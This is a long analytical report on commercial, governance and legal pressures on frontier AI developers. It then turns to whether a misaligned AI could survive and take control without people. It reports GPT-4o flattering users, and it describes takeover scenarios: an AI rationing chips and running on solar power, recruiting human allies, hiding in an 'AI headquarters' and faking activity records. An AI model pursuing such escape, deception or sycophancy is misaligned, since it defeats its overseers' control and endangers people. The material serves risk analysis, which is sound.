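Sharp falls in the shares of AI companies and their suppliers in the autumn give some idea of how investors' doubts affect developers. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and the chance that the Democrats' midterm win would slow data centre construction. On 4 December, news of OpenAI's flat revenue contributed to another fall, in which Nvidia lost 8 per cent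 and CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's cloud providers, lost 12 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

The November fall did not stop Anthropic from raising money. In late October, Tully reported that people expected the share sale to value the company at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion and raise about $100 billion. After the fall, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Demand was strong enough for it to sell more shares at a higher price, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The valuation was lower than people had expected in October, but the sale raised nearly as much money as they had expected. Meanwhile, Anthropic's spending commitments grew by $5.5 billion.

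Investors' doubts affected OpenAI more directly. It cut its fundraising target by a third and struggled to reach even that, though its difficulties began before the December fall. Yet it still forecasts using up almost as much cash in 2027 as in 2026. If the forecast reflects its plans, investors' reluctance has not yet forced deep cuts. That may change if the funding round fails or OpenAI has to postpone the share sale it plans for 2027.

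Developers' suppliers may run short of money first. Many smaller hosts borrow to buy chips, so they need lenders to believe developers can pay the rent. On 2 November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that compute could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its suppliers lost their financing. A week earlier, Elon Musk had written that lenders had almost completely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. His company SpaceX competes with those hosts, so he had reason to exaggerate, but his claim fits the sharp fall in CoreWeave's shares.

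Any such shortage would take time to affect Anthropic. It had $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments and expected to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by September 2027. If lenders refused to lend to the smaller hosts, Anthropic would mostly lose compute it was counting on for 2028 and later.

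## Do customers, investors and regulators push developers towards safety?

A developer that needs customers and investors must give them some of what they want and satisfy the governments of the countries where it sells. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "market-like forces" can spread safer practices through the industry, but he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

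### Why they might

Businesses lose money when a model invents a fact or deletes the wrong files, so they have reason to pay for a model that doesn't. Some of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it easier to oversee. Companies that buy AI agents and people worried about losing control of AI both want agents to follow instructions and admit mistakes.

Investors lose money if an accident leads to lawsuits or bans. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover threats to the business. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models might act outside its control, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the Pentagon dispute. Regulators can close a market, as the US government in effect did when its order took Fable offline for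 19 days.

Competition for staff may also push developers towards safety. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that almost every time a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his impression, and he gives no figures.

### Why they might not

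A buyer can test whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would escape its developer's control or help a stranger make a pathogen. Even a buyer who could test for these dangers would have little reason to pay extra for a safer model, because almost all the harm would fall on other people.

Competition also makes it expensive for a developer to be careful when its rivals are not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have a new model and could spend an extra month testing it. If only one waits, it loses $1 billion in sales to the other. Testing saves each developer that does it $0.3 billion in expected lawsuits. The table shows the first developer's gain or loss compared with both releasing immediately.

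| | The other developer waits | The other developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | +$0.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| First developer releases | +$1.0 billion | 0 |

Each of the two developers earns $0.7 billion more by releasing immediately than by waiting to run the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore release immediately, even though each would earn $0.3 billion more if both waited. A fine of more than $0.7 billion for skipping the tests would make both wait.

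In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, as Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Agreeing carried little risk for them because none had to slow down before the others.

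### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had unusual freedom to do this because it ran the charity that controlled OpenAI's business, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

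Investors could not outvote OpenAI's directors, but Microsoft, one of those investors, put pressure on them by offering jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also stood to lose money, because Altman's dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

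The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI depended on its staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

The episode is weaker evidence that investors punish caution about AI. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was worried about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a former director, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the board was trying to protect its ability to oversee the company, not to stop a particular model.

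The attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to agree that a safety committee under its charity could halt the release of a model. They had leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI made the change in October 2025.

### Users and the flattering model

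On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively. It praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Users complained about the update and mocked it online, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

Users had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and that this had weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

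In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Some users protested because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. That month, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

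Paying customers pushed OpenAI to keep GPT-4o despite its known faults, while public ridicule and a lawsuit pushed the company to be more careful. Few fans of the model remained by the time OpenAI overruled them, so it risked losing few customers.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

A campaign called QuitGPT began in early 2026, after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group that supports Donald Trump. It grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after the government's break with Anthropic. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

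Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal. The company kept the contract but added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. People could boycott OpenAI quickly because the deal was public and switching to Claude was free.

The campaign was small compared with OpenAI's business. Its organisers counted about 1.5 million participants in early March, some of whom had only signed a pledge or shared a post. ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users, so if every participant had left, OpenAI would have lost one user in 600. Bad publicity and unease among its staff probably worried the company more than the lost subscriptions.

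The protesters objected to a political donation and a military contract. No failed safety test seems to have led to a boycott of similar size. Such failures are harder for the public to understand and easier for a developer to keep private.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but the board can usually ignore the result. Several proposals have been about AI.

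| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Support | Votes held by founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | Almost none |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation | About 17% | About 61% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation | About 18% | About 51% |
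| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data for AI | About 36% | Almost none |

The low figures for Meta and Alphabet partly reflect who holds the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes can get at most 39 per cent. The 17 per cent in favour was therefore at least two-fifths of the votes cast by everyone else.

In all four proposals, shareholders asked for information. They did not ask a company to delay a model or prove that it was safe. Investors need this kind of information to judge the risks, but a shareholder who dislikes what they learn can do little except sell their shares.

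### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders sought extra votes partly for protection from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to elect most of the board.

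Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes how the votes were divided after the share sale.

| Group | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders, through one jointly held share | Cast 50.1% of votes on general matters, which is enough to elect three of seven directors | Cannot elect a majority of the board |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors, one of whom needs further approval | Cannot manage the company or set its strategy |
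| Employees | Vote on a few special matters | No vote on most decisions |
| Ordinary shareholders | Share 49.9% of votes on general matters | Lose whenever the founders vote together against them |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Hold shares without votes | Can vote only where the law requires it |

Suppose the four directors chosen by the trust want to hold back a model and the other three want to release it. The four have a majority, and they could replace a chief executive who defied them. The founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent of the vote to remove these four, because only the trust can do that. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Before the sale, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers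 on some issues.

According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), ordinary shareholders would have a say if most of the founders could not agree on how to vote, because the votes of the founders' special share would then be split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shares. The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no expiry date, so its influence should grow as founders leave.

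How the trust would use that influence is uncertain. Its trustees choose their own successors. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Outsiders also cannot tell how secure the trust is. Before the new share structure existed, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says the agreement that governs the trust is still not public, and presumes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust.

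The founders have money at stake as well as votes. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the share sale price. A delay that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost each of them $2 billion on paper, although they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to find out whether those with the authority to pause a release would keep it if the company missed a revenue target. The trust's directors would also need staff to carry out their decision. In 2023 a clear majority of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

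### The promise to pause

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A developer that is well ahead risks less by waiting.

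On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, organised the statement and also cited the dropped promise. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories were safety researchers, while others wanted AI development to go faster. The statement did not visibly frighten investors. By Zinner's account, the shares ended their second day at $88.91, above the offer price of $83.

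Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down by itself after all (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, which he calls "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

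Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters expect the training delay to have very little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that it will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic stopped only the pretraining run, so its researchers can keep improving their methods. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives.

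| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| Longer wait required by law | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days later, for a wait of 60 days |

During a waiting period, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so neither is independent evidence for the other. They also assume that developers would keep to the waiting periods as AI progress speeds up, when they would be most tempted to break the rule. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026)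 dismissed the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the idea that investors punish every delay. They may have thought this delay too short to matter, or taken it as a sign that Anthropic was in a strong enough position to wait.

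No customer, investor or regulator is known to have demanded the delay. Anthropic's leaders could choose it because ordinary shareholders could not stop them, but those shareholders could not force a longer delay either.

### Fines and duties

A law can remove the competitive disadvantage of waiting by making all developers wait. The main American laws on frontier developers do not do this, and mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing.

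| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and independent audits every year from 2028 |
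| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. At Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026, it earned that much in

$1 million ÷ ($16.28 billion ÷ 181 days) ≈ 0.011 days, or 16 minutes.

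In the third quarter it needed only eight minutes.

The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times New York's maximum for a first violation. A fine of 3 per cent also rises with a company's revenue, so it always equals about 11 days of sales.

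In the example of the two developers, only a fine above $700 million would make them wait. New York's fine is far too small, while the European maximum would be enough if developers were certain to pay it. If they saw only a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $250 million, and both would still release early.

The American laws may push developers towards safety more through the information they produce than through fines. Customers, hosts and other regulators can learn from an incident report that they need to act, and Illinois's audits will let outsiders check a developer's claims about itself. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would cost the developer far more than 11 days of sales there if the order lasted.

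New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should depend on the company rather than on training compute, which they, like Caputo, consider an increasingly poor guide to a model's abilities. They suggest annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Unlike a revenue threshold, this would cover a developer that kept its best models for its own research and earned nothing from them.

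### Liability and losses too large to insure

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, whereas a fine punishes it for breaking a rule even if nobody is harmed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the state's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer that failed to take such care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, as the parents in the GPT-4o case did, but they usually have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm.

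Liability works less well when the harm is greater than the company's value. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

but the shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is

0.01 × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion.

A safeguard that removed the risk for $30 billion would be worth far more than that to society, but less than that to the shareholders. They would have even less reason to pay for it if the disaster left no working courts, because nobody could then sue.

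Insurance could push developers towards safety, because insurers inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A month earlier, it had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, which is a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

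Insurers can cope with one large claim more easily than with thousands at once. Fires in different towns are mostly independent, so the premiums from many towns can pay for the few that burn. But thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, and a single fault could hurt them all on the same day. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $750 billion of capital in 2025, less than a tenth of the cost of the $10 trillion disaster in the example.

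Nuclear power has a partial solution to the same problem. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all operators pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits operators' liability to roughly that amount. A similar fund for frontier AI would give developers a reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. Governments and victims would still bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.

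The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused an accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the worse outcome. Suppose an accident did $100 million of damage and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion. The punitive damages would be about $10 billion. A court would have to estimate that chance with very little evidence. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Following that guidance would keep them below $1 billion here.

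## Would a misaligned AI be held back by its need for people?

Fines and damages put pressure on a company, but a misaligned AI that had escaped its developer's control would not pay them. It would still need electricity, repairs and, eventually, new chips, all of which people provide. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has argued that an AI that killed everyone would therefore probably destroy itself.

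The argument responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about misaligned AI. In 2022 he wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI looked at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts pointed out that those deaths would endanger the AI too. People run the power plants, and they make and install the parts that keep the grid working. Chips last about five to seven years, and new ones come from a supply chain with only a few companies at each step. Much of the knowledge behind it exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

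The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems run on machines that people power, repair and replace.
2. The AI has long-term goals, so it has a reason to survive.
3. It cannot be sure that it could do all this work itself until it has tried.
4. People would notice it trying.

If all four are true, an AI that killed everyone without practising first would be betting its future on untested skills.

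AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to run power stations and chip factories without help, but thinks the AI would have to test its skills before relying on them. Giving robots hands as good as a person's would not guarantee that they could do the work, since most people find skilled work hard to learn.

The AI could also practise first, but AI Impacts replies that people would spot an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. Or the AI could force or persuade skilled workers to serve it until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts says this would be difficult because the AI would need all the necessary workers, who live in many countries, not just a few it had picked for being easy to persuade.

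Finally, an AI without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to kill everyone, since the usual fear is that an AI would do so to gain lasting control of resources. AI Impacts admits that this answer is incomplete, because some people commit murder-suicide.

Even an AI that was indifferent to its own survival would have to outlast society to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied how an AI might cause human extinction and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to find and kill them after society had collapsed. Vermeer therefore lists the ability to operate without people as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction, although an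 AI without that ability could still kill billions.

One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it never considered these problems from the AI's side, and so missed obvious ways to reduce them. The chips' lifespan is a good place to look for such ways.

### How long would the machines last?

Suppose that every chip lasts exactly six years, that the ages of the chips in use are evenly spread from zero to six years, and that production stops today. The chips that still work after *t* years are those that are now less than 6 − *t* years old, so

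share left = 1 − *t* ÷ 6.

Half the chips are gone in three years, but a younger stock lasts longer. If purchases had doubled every year before production stopped, most of the chips would be nearly new.

| Years after production stops | Left if ages are evenly spread | Left if purchases had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

With the younger stock it takes about five years to lose half the chips, but the other half then fail within a single year.

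An AI could make this supply last longer by running fewer chips. With no customers left to serve, it might need only a tenth of them. The chips' ages are evenly spread, and they have three years of work left on average, so if they wore out only in use, running a tenth at a time would make the supply last about 30 years.

Electricity would be a more urgent problem. Most power plants need fuel deliveries and operators, so much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar panels could keep a small site going. The eight-chip server described earlier, which can hold the largest open-weight model, draws about 14 kilowatts. If panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average, the server would need about 175 panels of 400 watts each (70 kilowatts in total), plus batteries for the night and some extra power for cooling. A few copies of a model might keep running for years this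 way if robots could replace whatever broke, but they would still be a long way from making a new chip.

### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed this as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in so many ways that some think it has already arrived.

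| Aim | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Stay switched on | Maintain and repair power plants, the grid, data centres and robots |
| Make more chips | Mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits on them with lithography machines |
| House and power more copies | Construct data centres and power plants |
| Keep growing | Find new materials and sources of energy, cope with heat and pollution, and prepare for solar storms |

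An AI could have the skills to replace people and still depend on them. If people were still running the power plants, for example, there might be no robots in place to take over when those people died. Cotra expects the time between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it to be short, because companies that make chips and AI will race to automate their own work once they can.

She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she expects AI systems to take over AI research first and produce systems that can learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's models need. After that, she expects self-sufficiency to be mainly a matter of putting AI to work in enough places and making enough robots.

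### Cotra and Lee on when it might happen

Cotra defended her forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the material and too little fails to grip it. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars were.

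Repair worries Lee even more. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need mending after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. To use invented numbers, if a robot worked for seven days between breakdowns and each repair took another robot two days, repairs would use up 29 per cent of the robots' work. If each repair took seven days, the robots would have no time for anything else. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably as production grows. But reliability is harder to forecast, as he learned from watching the self-driving car company Waymo try to get from handling 99 per cent of situations correctly to 99.99 per cent.

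They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the kind that workers have but never write down. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. On the figures above, an AI in the same position could run out of chips first. Cotra replied that AI systems will probably have acquired much of this knowledge before they are in that position, because TSMC cannot keep up with demand and automating its work would be profitable. Cleverer systems could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee was not sure that automation would be so profitable, because he suspected that chip factories had already automated most of the routine work, leaving people to fix machines when something unusual went wrong.

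Lee also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a person. Those people would be scattered around the world, in mines, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces under buildings. An AI that needed something from a mine in Chile would still need somebody at that mine.

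Cotra sees another possible route besides robots. Highly intelligent AI systems might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds it hard to call this very unlikely, but Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

### What robots can do now

Recent tests support Cotra's view that robots have been held back by a lack of intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, but the week after its release in September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) called the result after five rounds astonishingly good.

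The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The tasks had not changed, so most of the gain probably came from better control rather than better robot hands.

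Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found the same acceleration across five sets of tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least four times in five rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. General-purpose language models took the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. But robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

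Google DeepMind's models did better at a single job on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order for assembly, with 96 per cent success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not give the number of trials or the speed of the line. The newest model was less reliable at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, succeeding 52 per cent of the time, up from zero, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

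A 4 per cent failure rate is tolerable when a person can step in. With nobody to help, a robot that succeeded at each step 96 per cent of the time would complete a 20-step repair without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time, and a 100-step repair less than 2 per cent of the time. Robots can retry some steps, but not if a mistake has broken the part being repaired.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast from a low base. Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026). More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total for those two industries. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*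 (2026) reports that makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, and that robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops accounted for most of the growth.

Companies that want humanoids for physical work are still moving cautiously. The American logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids for longer than most, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

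Production could grow much faster if the robots became useful. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that today's suppliers make enough parts for about 500,000 humanoids a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they thought production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million was plausible. These figures would be lower if the robots had very dexterous hands, which could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, and higher if robots helped build other robots.

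How many robots the world could keep in service depends on how long each one lasts:

robots in service = robots made per year × years each one lasts.

Producing ten million robots a year would eventually sustain 50 million if each lasted five years, but only 10 million if each lasted one. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Judged only by the number of robots, her ten-year forecast is possible, but only if the robots are durable. The tests described here measure whether a robot completes a task, not how many months it works before it needs repair, so they don't resolve Lee's main doubt.

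Cotra said she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated, but it has advanced instead. Lee said he would expect a shorter wait if he saw rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoids, even ones with clumsy hands. That growth has begun, but mostly in robots that entertain people or collect data.

### Control without self-sufficiency

An AI could need millions of people and still rule them. Kings depended on farmers and soldiers, who could have brought them down by refusing together to work or fight. They seldom did, because anyone who refused alone risked punishment. In Emerson's terms, the king depended heavily on his subjects as a group but hardly at all on any one of them. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

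Holden Karnofsky described how that might happen in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed AI systems no cleverer than people, but very numerous. If training such a system takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the computers that trained it could instead provide

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of work.

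That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky argued that if these systems turned against people, they would first need a place safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They could recruit human allies with money, lies, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, and the operation might look to the authorities like an ordinary investment firm. Alternatively, the systems could stay on their developer's machines and fake the records of what they were doing.

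This weakens AI Impacts' reply about persuading workers. Miners, power engineers and chip technicians already do the work for wages and rarely know whose computers it supports, so the AI would not have to win them over. Only the allies who rented its servers or hid its activities would need to know about it.

The number of people an AI needs still matters. Paying 10 million people $50,000 a year each would cost $500 billion, more than seven times what Anthropic earns in a year at its third-quarter rate. Paying 10,000 people the same salary would cost $500 million, which Anthropic earned in less than three days. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, willing or coerced helpers could be enough.

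Lee thinks the number will stay far above that for a long time. But he agrees that AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots can do everything, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing as they were told. He hopes people would not put up with it. In such a society, the AI's needs would give it a reason to keep useful workers alive and fed, but not to let them make decisions or to look after anyone whose work it could do without.

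### Building a replacement in plain sight

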